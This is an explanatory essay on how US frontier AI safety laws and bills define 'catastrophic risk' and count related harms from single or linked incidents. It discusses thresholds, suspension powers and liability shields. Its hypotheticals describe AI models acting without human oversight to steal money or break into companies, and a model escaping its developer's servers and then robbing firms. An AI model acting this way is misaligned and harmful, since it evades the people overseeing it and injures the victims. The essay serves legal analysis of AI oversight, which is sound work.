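# How AI safety laws can count related harms towards a catastrophe threshold

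## What a catastrophic-harm threshold counts

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Three US states have enacted one. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which it rewrote in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) in July 2026. All three laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

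Most of these duties refer to one defined term, catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. Every frontier developer must tell the state when such a risk has caused harm. The definition includes a threshold, the amount of harm at which it starts to apply: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

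Applying a threshold requires knowing which harms to add together. If one AI model steals $100 million from each of twelve banks, the thefts pass the threshold when added together, at $1.2 billion, but each falls far below it when counted separately. The wording that determines which harms are added together is the law's counting rule. In all three state laws, the counting rule is "arising from a single incident".

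### The definition, element by element

California's definition came first, and the other two states copied it. It is in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so it can apply before anyone is hurt. Before release, a developer considers which outcomes are foreseeable and whether the chance of each is material. SB 53 sets no probability for "material". The definition also applies after the fact, because harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is one kind of critical safety incident, the Act's term for an event that a frontier developer must report. The rule for counting harms therefore also affects which past events developers must report to the state.

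The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This covers a model that only the developer's own staff use, and probably one stolen from the developer's servers, even if it was never available to the public.

For a harm to count under SB 53, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to it, which is a looser requirement than causing it. If a terrorist group kills people with a nerve agent it made with a model's help, the developer's decision to deploy the model may have contributed materially, even though the group did the killing. SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute".

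The Act sets separate thresholds for casualties and property damage. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 20 dead and 31 seriously injured make 51 people and meet the threshold, while exactly 50 would not. The Act does not define "serious injury". Casualties and property damage cannot be combined, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million of property meets neither threshold. "Property" covers tangible and intangible property, but section 22757.16 excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack wipes out $300 million of a company's property and its shares then fall by $3 billion, only the $300 million counts.

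A single-incident clause counts only harm from one incident. SB 53 has such a clause but does not define "incident". The clause comes directly after "property", with no comma, so a reader could apply it to property damage alone and add up casualties from any number of incidents. This reading is hard to defend because the list of model conduct that follows is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase applied only to property damage, so would the list, and the definition would cover any 51 serious injuries to which a frontier model materially contributed. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois Act, paraphrases the same definition with a comma before the clause, which applies the clause to both casualties and property damage. A drafter can avoid the argument by putting "in a single incident" ahead of both the casualty and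 property-damage thresholds.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
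- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes many harms regardless of their size. If a ransomware gang used a model to write its code, directed the model at every step and caused $2 billion in damage in one attack, the damage would be twice the threshold. The attack would still not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because humans supervised the model and it stayed under its user's control. But the first item on the list, help with a weapon, applies however closely a human directs the model.

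SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people could already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the Act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Loosening the single-incident clause changes neither the conduct list nor these exclusions, so harms that fail the conduct list or fall under an exclusion would still not count towards the total.

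### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois definitions are close to copies of California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that replaced the original RAISE Act and its different term "critical harm", has the same risk wording, two categories of harm, single-incident clause and conduct list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has all of these too. Both bills also exclude loss of equity value from property damage, New York's in section 1423 and Illinois's in section 25(c) of the engrossed version. Neither defines "incident" or "serious injury".

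The remaining differences are at the edges:

- California has a second definition, in its Labor Code, for the rules that protect whistleblowers. It has the same counting rule but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a frontier model. An employee of a frontier developer who discloses a danger from one of the company's smaller models can therefore have protection. Illinois uses one definition throughout, and New York's Act has no whistleblower rules.
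- In California and New York, giving a third party access to a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. Illinois adds research to those purposes. The effect on catastrophic risk is probably slight, since the definition also covers development, storage and use.
- New York's Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research by accredited New York colleges.
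- California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Catastrophic risk is not on its list, so the counting rule has no scheduled review there. In New York and Illinois, the agencies that run the law can recommend updates to any part of it in their annual reports.

Summaries of these laws are less reliable than the texts. Davis Wright Tremaine correctly calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two, but the firm's list of model conduct includes fraud, while the Illinois Act includes only theft by false pretense. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds a condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk" to the item on evading control, but that condition is part of the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident.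 Either error would change which harms count towards the threshold.

The laws take effect at different times. The dates below come from the Acts, Wiley's alert and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| State | Where the definition stands | Enacted | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11(c) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
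| New York | General Business Law, section 1420(3) | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315, section 5 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; safety-framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

Latham & Watkins dates the Illinois signing to July 7. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), published on Monday, July 6, reports that the governor signed the bill that day. July 6 is more likely to be correct.

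### Size and counting rule

A threshold thus has a size and a counting rule, and changing either one changes which harms meet it. There are two basic ways to compare a set of harms X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ with a threshold T.

Largest-harm count: the definition applies if max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > T.

Under a summed count, the definition applies if the harms together exceed the threshold, that is, if X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > T. The sum includes only harms that have whatever link the law requires.

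If T is $1 billion, a single loss of $1.2 billion passes on both the largest-harm count and the summed count. Twelve linked losses of $100 million have the same total, but each is a tenth of the threshold, so they pass only on the summed count. Because harms are never negative, their sum is always at least as large as the largest harm. Moving from the largest-harm count to the summed count can therefore add cases but cannot remove any, if everything else stays the same.

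Adjusting the threshold T is a poor substitute for choosing the right counting rule. If only the largest harm counts, a legislature would have to set T below $100 million to cover the twelve losses, and the law would then also cover every isolated loss of $100 million. Under a summed count, the twelve losses and the single loss both come to $1.2 billion, so any T high enough to exclude the twelve also excludes the single one, and a drafter who wants to treat the two cases differently has to change the counting rule.

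Most real wordings fall between these two counts. The whole range can be described as sorting harms into groups, adding up the harms within each group, and comparing the largest group total with T. Treating each incident as its own group gives the largest-harm count, while putting every harm into one group gives a grand total. The groups are determined by the linking test, which is the relation that separate incidents must have before a law adds their harms, such as a shared cause or a shared attacker.

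Even the largest-harm count involves some addition. If an explosion injures 60 people, a single-incident clause adds up those injuries because they come from one event. Each X is the harm from one incident, so the count depends on where one incident stops and the next begins. Casualties add up differently from money. The state laws count people, so someone injured in two linked attacks should count once, whereas two losses of $100 million to the same bank total $200 million.

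The gap between the counts is even wider when the definition is based on risk. Suppose a developer can foresee its model carrying out about 3,000 unsupervised thefts a year, averaging $400,000 each, for an expected total of $1.2 billion. Under a largest-harm count, the developer could leave these thefts out of its catastrophic-risk assessment, because the chance that any one theft exceeds $1 billion is close to zero. Under a summed count that linked all of a year's thefts, they might well be the main item in that assessment.

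### Catching too much or too little

How good a counting rule is depends on the law's purpose. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside that purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. The same definition can be both.

The twelve thefts of $100 million each could happen in two ways. In the first, a single model acting without supervision exploits the same weakness at twelve banks within a week. In the second, twelve customers who have never met each set up an unsupervised agent on that model, and over three years each agent commits one of the thefts by a different method. A law meant to warn officials about new and dangerous model behaviour should cover the first version. A largest-harm count would miss it, and is under-inclusive for that purpose. A law that reserves a drastic measure, such as an order to shut a model down, for sudden disasters has little reason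 to cover the second version, so a count that adds up all the harm the model has ever caused would be over-inclusive.

The California and New York laws open with findings about their purpose, but these don't settle whether a single-incident clause is too narrow. The Illinois Act has no findings. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as their main worries and called them catastrophic risks. A single-incident clause works well for a biological attack, which can kill thousands of people at once, but less well for hacking, which often comes as a series of smaller intrusions. The legislators also wrote that incident reports are meant to keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The clause looks too narrow for that purpose, since an ongoing risk more or less by definition shows up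 in several incidents, though the word "catastrophic" makes it easier to defend. New York's findings repeat the point about ongoing and emerging risks but leave out the list of examples, so they offer even less help in choosing between these two views.

### The drafter's three choices

Someone writing a definition of this kind has to decide what it counts, what links the harms and what limits the total.

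A catastrophic-harm threshold counts specified types of harm from specified kinds of conduct. The state laws count deaths, serious injuries and property damage from three kinds of model conduct, subject to their exclusions. A drafter could add other economic losses or drop the requirement that the model acted without human supervision. Either change would increase the total under any counting rule.

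A linking test determines which harms count together towards the threshold. The state laws use the strictest test available, which combines harms only if they come from the same incident. Looser tests might combine harms from separate incidents that involve the same attacker, technical fault or model.

The limit is whatever stops the total from growing, such as a fixed length of time or the boundary of one model or one attack campaign. It is the easiest of the three to forget, because the single-incident clause in the state laws supplies both the link and the limit. The count ends when the incident ends. If a drafter finds that clause too narrow and removes it without a replacement, the remaining words still refer to "a frontier model". On a plausible reading, every qualifying harm involving that model then goes into one total that never resets. Enough small thefts involving a popular model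 would eventually push the total past $1 billion, possibly years after release, even if nothing unusual happened that day.

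## First decide what follows from crossing the threshold

When losses from many small thefts push a model's total harm past $1 billion, what happens next depends on the law. The developer may have to add to its risk assessment, or the government may gain the power to shut the model down. Under one Illinois bill, victims could lose the right to sue the developer. The same way of counting can be too narrow for one purpose and too wide for another, so a drafter needs to know what the definition will trigger before wording it.

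A law often uses one term to trigger several provisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework whose evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the undefined term "severe risk". Defining the term would solve only part of the problem. A single definition would apply the same counting rule to all three provisions, even though the two kinds of mistake harm different people in different ways under each.

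| What the definition triggers | Cost of counting too little | Cost of counting too much |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess risk | The developer can leave out a serious danger | Extra analysis, and less attention to the worst risks |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee can lose a job over a justified warning | The company loses some confidentiality |
| Power to suspend a model | Officials cannot stop a dangerous model | Users lose a model whose harms are ordinary |
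| Immunity from liability | The developer faces lawsuits that the shield was meant to prevent | Victims lose compensation |

### Risk assessments and whistleblowers

For a duty to assess risk, counting too much harm is usually a less serious mistake than counting too little. It makes the developer spend more time on analysis, and a long chapter on petty theft could draw attention away from a bioweapon risk. But counting too little lets the developer leave out a large and predictable harm, such as thousands of small thefts a year.

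The gap matters more when the law compares a model's risks with its benefits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 (H.R. 9925), would require this comparison for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would have to hire a licensed outside reviewer, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, to check whether its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

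The bill has the same single-incident clause as the state laws, but no such limit applies to benefits. If a model saves two million users $1,000 a year each, the reviewer can count $2 billion in benefits. If unsupervised agents running on the model also steal $1.2 billion a year through hundreds of separate thefts, with almost no chance that any one exceeds $1 billion, the reviewer can't count any of those losses as risk. A drafter who wants a fair comparison has to add up benefits and harms in the same way.

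Laws should also count harms generously when the threshold determines whether a whistleblower is protected. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Suppose an employee finds that a model has carried out 300 thefts of $5 million each and expects more like them. The thefts total $1.5 billion, but under the single-incident clause the danger is probably not a catastrophic risk, so this protection would not apply. Another rule, such as the one for reporting violations of SB 53, might still protect the employee.

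"Reasonable cause" helps an employee who misjudges the facts, for example by overestimating how much an attack would cost. It may not help one who misreads the counting rule, since a court could treat that as a question of law. No court will have ruled on how to count harms when the employee decides whether to speak, and the employee often won't have the company's loss records. If the employee counts too much, the company suffers relatively little harm, because SB 53 covers disclosures to authorities and responsible colleagues, not to the press. A drafter could reasonably leave the size test out of whistleblower rules.

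The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, points out that an earlier and much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, included it. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it would not protect an employee who did so from dismissal.

### The power to suspend a model

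The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power depends on how the bill defines catastrophic risk. Section 2(6) of the sponsors' print of July 22, 2026 uses the same thresholds as the state laws and the same phrase, "arising from a single incident", so harms from separate incidents do not count together towards a threshold. Like the state laws, the bill does not define "incident".

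The federal bill's wording differs from California's in two ways that affect counting. One is a comma before "arising from", which makes it clearer that the clause applies to casualties as well as property. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, supports that reading by placing "in a single incident" after both kinds of harm.

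The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help with. SB 53 leaves out a $2 billion ransomware attack that humans direct at every step. Such an attack might qualify under this bill if the ransomware is a cyber weapon, which the bill doesn't define, and the model's help was not publicly available. Criminals can use the same cyber weapon on many targets, so the definition now includes more of the harm caused by many small incidents, though it still measures each incident separately.

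The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is unlikely or years away. A court would probably require more urgency, given the ordinary meaning of "imminent". If the court didn't, the counting rule and the conduct list would be the main limits on the Secretary's power.

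An order would go through several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The burden of proof is on the Secretary.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
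4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after a new finding on the facts at that time.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

Suppose a model's unsupervised agents break into 40 companies in a month and destroy $40 million of property at each, for a total of $1.6 billion. Unless the break-ins count as one incident, the Secretary could not suspend the model based on that total. The Secretary would have to show a material risk that one incident would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Canary Institute similarly argues that, under the bill as a whole, developers would have to report several kinds of incident that involve no harm, but the government could act only on very large events.

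The opposite mistake is to keep a running total of harms for each model, which would give the government too much power because any widely used model could eventually be suspended for ordinary crime. A suspension also affects every customer, even those with no connection to the thefts. These are good reasons to count more strictly for suspension than for risk assessment, though the bill's time limits and hearings weaken them somewhat. The Secretary can also restrict a single use of a model instead of suspending the model, so a drafter could allow a looser count for a narrow restriction and keep the single-incident clause for a full suspension.

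The counting rule also affects the powers of other officials. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a series of smaller attacks falls outside both the Secretary's power and this limit on other officials, so another agency could still act against the series if some other law allowed it to. Counting related harms together would therefore give Commerce more authority and could reduce the authority of other federal officials.

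Two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, the definition of catastrophic risk could determine which department had the power to act.

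#### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that it was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees the same day. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September the bill's other lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible.

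By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. It lists wider incident reporting and new audit requirements among the changes, but no change to the counting rule. Trahan released a summary on November 19 but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

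The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its unpassed bills lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both the House and the committee that has been handling the bill. The July text is most useful as a detailed model for later drafts.

The rewrite could also affect which counting rules states may use. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so a state could not use a looser counting rule to expand those duties. Under Trahan's November summary, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A state law that added related incidents together for risk assessments would probably qualify, since it would require developers to assess more.

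#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pitched a competing draft to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes Politico's October 16, 2026 report on it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

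CNA's summary of Anthropic's draft does not mention a counting rule. The draft's numbers match the FRONTIER Act's, but the two could treat the 40 break-ins differently. If Anthropic's draft has a single-incident clause, the break-ins would count separately unless someone could show that they were one incident. If it has no incident wording, the government could argue that they add up to $1.6 billion. This would matter especially for cyberattacks, because the summary does not mention a requirement that the model acted without human oversight. Without that requirement, the draft would also cover attacks in which criminals used a model as a tool.

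The proposals also differ in who decides. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first, and the courts generally cannot review the order until it is final. Requiring a judge's approval makes a looser count less dangerous, because someone outside the department checks the calculation before users lose the model. But it could slow the government down in an emergency. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It does not report his view on counting.

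### When the definition is a shield

If crossing the threshold brings immunity, counting harms widely has the opposite of its usual effect. An example is the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which is separate from SB 315, the bill the state enacted. SB 3444 defines "critical harm" as harm that a frontier model causes or materially enables and that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does $1 billion or more in damage to rights in property. The harm must also have come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human had done it.

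A developer would not be liable for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published and followed a safety protocol and had published a transparency report when it released the model. Victims of an AI accident could not sue such a developer for negligence, which is often their most realistic claim.

The bill's definition of critical harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If it did, the shield would not apply to the twelve bank thefts of $100 million each, all by one unsupervised model, and each bank could bring a negligence claim. As the bill is written, the developer could argue that the thefts are a single critical harm of $1.2 billion and that none of the banks can recover damages. An Illinois court might resist this reading, since courts often interpret immunities narrowly, but the bill has no wording that the court could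 use to separate the thefts.

Adding up harm over time can also affect claims for earlier losses. The tenth theft brings the total to exactly $1 billion, which is enough under SB 3444. The first nine banks could sue before that theft, but afterwards the developer could argue that their losses have become part of a critical harm. The bill does not explain what happens to claims already in court. The developer would also have a reason to prove that its model did more damage than anyone had alleged. If the banks had found only $950 million in losses, the developer would win its case by proving another $50 million.

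A single-incident clause would remove most of these problems, but the shield would still protect developers only from claims over the largest disasters. A supporter could argue that such claims might bankrupt a developer, and that immunity is a fair reward for publishing and following a safety plan. If a legislature accepts that argument, it should still count harms narrowly, because each harm added to the total can take away someone's claim.

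Immunity can also be hidden in a bill that mainly regulates. The FRONTIER Act protects the outside reviewers from most lawsuits over losses that result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by a reviewer's willful misconduct. Replacing the single-incident clause with one that covers related incidents would therefore let the Secretary suspend a model over a string of smaller attacks, but it would also stop the victims from suing a careless reviewer. A drafter who wants only the broader suspension power needs a separate definition for the immunity.

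SB 3444 has the same conflict. It requires developers' safety protocols to explain how they test for critical harm, so counting related harms broadly would make developers plan for more cases but also reduce their liability.

Some liability proposals don't depend on the size of the harm, so nobody would need to add victims' losses together. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes a discussion draft of Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. On that description, each victim's claim would depend on what the system did to that victim.

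### Risk before the event and harm after it

Immunity applies to harm that has already happened. A court has a list of losses, with dates and victims, and investigators may have found their causes. The court has to decide which losses to count together. Risk assessment and suspension mostly concern future harm, so a developer or official has to estimate how likely losses are to pass the threshold. A linking test is harder to apply in advance because nobody yet knows which incidents will share a cause.

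A definition that adds incidents together must also specify whether past harm counts towards a future risk. Suppose a model's thefts have already cost $990 million, and another $11 million theft is likely. If past losses count, that theft would take the total past the $1 billion threshold, so the risk of crossing it is high. If only future losses count, the same theft is about 1% of the threshold. Under a single-incident clause, this question arises only for an ongoing incident.

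How a law counts harms can also greatly change a forecast. Suppose a developer expects one model to cause 200 independent incidents a year, all involving conduct the law lists. Each incident has a mean loss of $6 million and a 0.01% chance of exceeding $1 billion.

Under a single-incident clause, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one incident exceeds $1 billion:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198, or about 2%.

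The expected total for the year is 200 × $6 million, or $1.2 billion. The total may still be unlikely to exceed the $1 billion threshold, because a few enormous losses can raise an average without making a typical year any worse. The chance of crossing the threshold depends on how the losses are spread, as shown by three examples with the same mean loss and the same 0.01% chance of a loss above $1 billion.

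| Loss per incident | Chance that at least one incident exceeds $1 billion | Expected total | Chance that the total exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always $5.8 million; 1 in 10,000 costs $2 billion | 2% | $1.2 billion | 100% |
| Usually $0.8 million; 1 in 100 costs $500 million; 1 in 10,000 costs $2 billion | 2% | $1.2 billion | 60% |
| Almost always $1 million; 1 in 10,000 costs $50 billion | 2% | $1.2 billion | 2% |

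In the first example, 200 ordinary incidents already cost $1.16 billion, so the total passes the $1 billion threshold every year. In the second, passing it usually takes two of the $500 million incidents. In the third, ordinary incidents add up to only about $200 million, and the total passes the threshold only in a year with a $50 billion disaster, so adding the incidents together makes no difference to whether it is passed.

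These figures assume the incidents are independent. If one software flaw caused the $500 million incidents in the second example to cluster, the expected total would stay the same, but the annual total would probably exceed $1 billion less often, and by more when it did. A developer that reports only an expected total leaves out the information needed to apply either counting rule.

What the results mean depends on the legal consequence. A 2% yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident might well count as a "material" risk under the state laws. If so, the developer has to assess it under either counting rule, though a summed count would also make the developer look at the ordinary losses. The counting rule matters much more for suspension. If the Secretary could add a year's incidents together, the model in the first example could be suspended every year, even if it had not changed.

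### Questions to answer before choosing the words

- What happens when the definition applies? List every duty, power, protection and immunity that uses the term, including any in other sections of the bill.
- Who benefits from a larger total? If it is the public for one provision and the developer for another, the bill needs two definitions.
- Does each provision concern future risk, past harm or both? For future risk, the text should state how likely the harm must be and over what period.
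- Does harm that has already happened count towards a future risk? If it does, the text needs a point at which old losses drop out of the total.
- Who does the counting, and what can they see? An employee has a few internal documents, a reviewer may have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, and a court may have years of evidence.
- How easily can someone correct a wrong count? A developer can revise an assessment, and a suspension order can lapse after 45 days. A victim who loses a claim because of an immunity may have no other way to recover the money.

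## Requiring a single incident

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 had a broader counting rule, which covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a casualty threshold of more than 100 people. The September 5 version, which the governor signed later that month, counted only harm from "a single incident" and lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people. Both versions set the property threshold at more than $1 billion.

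One of these changes makes the threshold easier to meet, and the other makes it harder. Suppose terrorists make a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model. One attack that kills 60 people passes the September threshold but not the July one. Six attacks that kill 20 people each, 120 in total, pass the July threshold if they belong to one scheme. Under the September text, they pass only if at least three of them count as the same incident.

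### How the words disappeared

The July wording appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July 16 hearing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had agreed to amendments that lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. Staff discussed several of the other amendments at length, including outside audits and faster reports of urgent incidents, but gave no reason for the lower number.

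LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, lists three later amendments, on July 17, September 2 and September 5. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" were most likely cut in the last one. An Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 version, *SB 53* (2025), still describes much of the July design, in which the Attorney General could redefine which developers the bill covered, and the September 5 amendments replaced that design. In July the words came directly before "involving a dangerous capability", a defined term. The final text replaces that term with a list of model conduct, so a drafter could easily have cut the words while rewriting the end of the sentence.

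The lower casualty threshold already appears in the September 2 floor analysis, so it came before the stricter counting rule. This makes it unlikely that one was traded for the other.

The official explanations of the final text don't mention the counting rule. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September 11, lists thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed since July to address opposition concerns. One is "narrowing and refining various definitions", such as by merging dangerous capability into catastrophic risk. In CalMatters' transcript of that day's hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener also goes through the amendments. He credits intensive work with stakeholders and the governor's administration but doesn't mention the deleted words.

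Industry letters do not explain the single-incident requirement either. In the passages that committee staff reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups ask for a bright line, but they want it for deciding what a whistleblower may report. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". In its letter, it objected to the wording on how likely harm must be and to abstract risks such as a model evading human control, but did not object to adding up incidents. Staff reprinted this complaint in the Assembly's floor analysis of the September 5 text, *SB 53* (2025), even though the definition had changed.

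This silence is weak evidence, because the amendments had gone into print late the previous week and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The deletion was more likely a concession to developers, since it fits a broader pattern of such concessions, but a drafter could have made the same edit to tidy up a long sentence.

### What counts as one incident

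On a narrow reading of the final text, an incident is one act at one place and time, together with the harm it causes. On a broad reading, an incident can be one connected campaign. If an unsupervised agent breaks into one company on Monday and another on Thursday as part of the same plan, that is two incidents on the narrow reading and one on the broad reading.

"One place" is a poor test for online attacks. An agent could release one piece of malware that destroys data at 2,000 companies in 30 countries within an hour. Even a strict reader would probably call this one incident, because the agent acted once. The narrow reading is more convincing if the act is mainly what defines an incident, and place and time are evidence of whether there was one act or several.

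#### Ordinary meaning

An incident is usually a distinct event, which favours the narrow reading. If a burglar robs ten houses in a month, most people would call that a string of incidents. But the word implies no time limit. A security team might treat an intruder's two months inside a company's network as one incident, even if the intruder stole files every night. People tend to start a new count when there is a new attack or victim, rather than after a certain number of days.

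#### The force of "single"

The word "single" limits the number of incidents to one but doesn't limit the incident's size, just as a single war can last for years. It does show that legislators did not want to add up all the harm involving a model, but the broad reading is consistent with that because it still excludes unconnected attacks. The word supports the narrow reading only a little, mostly through its emphasis, since a drafter who had connected campaigns in mind would be unlikely to choose it.

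#### "Arising from"

Courts often read "arising from" as requiring only a loose causal link. If terrorists release a pathogen once at an airport and 10,000 people die in 40 countries over the next six months, all the deaths arise from one release. A single-incident clause can therefore cover harm that spreads widely and takes months to appear.

The same words provide the best argument for counting some campaigns under SB 53. The Act's conduct list includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Suppose a model escapes once from its developer's servers and then robs 30 firms. The escape is itself a listed kind of incident, and every later loss arguably arises from it, so even someone who accepts the narrow reading could add the losses together.

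A developer would answer that each robbery is also an incident of a listed kind, and that each loss arises from its own robbery. But a loss can arise from both the robbery and the earlier escape, and the Act doesn't require a court to choose the nearer incident. The argument for adding the losses is therefore strong when a campaign begins with an escape. It doesn't apply when a criminal sets up an agent and controls it throughout, because no earlier escape connects the robberies.

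#### The deleted words

When legislators remove words from a bill, courts often infer that they don't want the law to cover what those words covered. By that reasoning, a scheme or course of conduct no longer qualifies unless it is also a single incident. The July text supports this reading whatever the motive for the deletion was, because "scheme" and "course of conduct" would have added almost nothing if "incident" already included every connected campaign.

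The drafters also knew how to cover repeated attacks, since SB 1047, Wiener's vetoed bill of 2024, had mentioned a "series of cyberattacks".

The inference has limits, though:

- No one gave a reason for the deletion, so it could have been a tidying edit by someone who thought "incident" was enough.
- Most legislators may not have noticed it. The synopsis on the first page of the September committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with no counting rule. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which staff wrote for the Senate's final vote, refers to "events" that cause that much harm. The Senate approved the bill on September 13, eight days after the last amendment.
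- The deletion doesn't show where an incident ends. It suggests that some schemes fall outside the definition, but a three-hour attack on five hospitals might be both a scheme and an incident.
- It carries less weight in New York and Illinois, because a court there would be relying on another state's drafts.

A California court would probably choose the narrow reading for a campaign that needs a new attack on each victim. The July wording is the strongest evidence for that reading. A court would be more likely to choose the broad reading if the attacks overlapped or all depended on one earlier event.

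### The federal definition of mass killings

Federal law has used the same phrase since 2013, also without defining "incident". Section 530C of title 28 of the U.S. Code defines mass killings as three or more killings "in a single incident" and sets no limit on how far apart the killings can be in distance or time.

Suppose a man kills his brother at home, drives ten miles and kills two colleagues at work an hour later. The three deaths amount to a mass killing if the whole spree is one incident, but not if the attacks at home and at work are separate incidents, because neither then has enough deaths to meet the definition.

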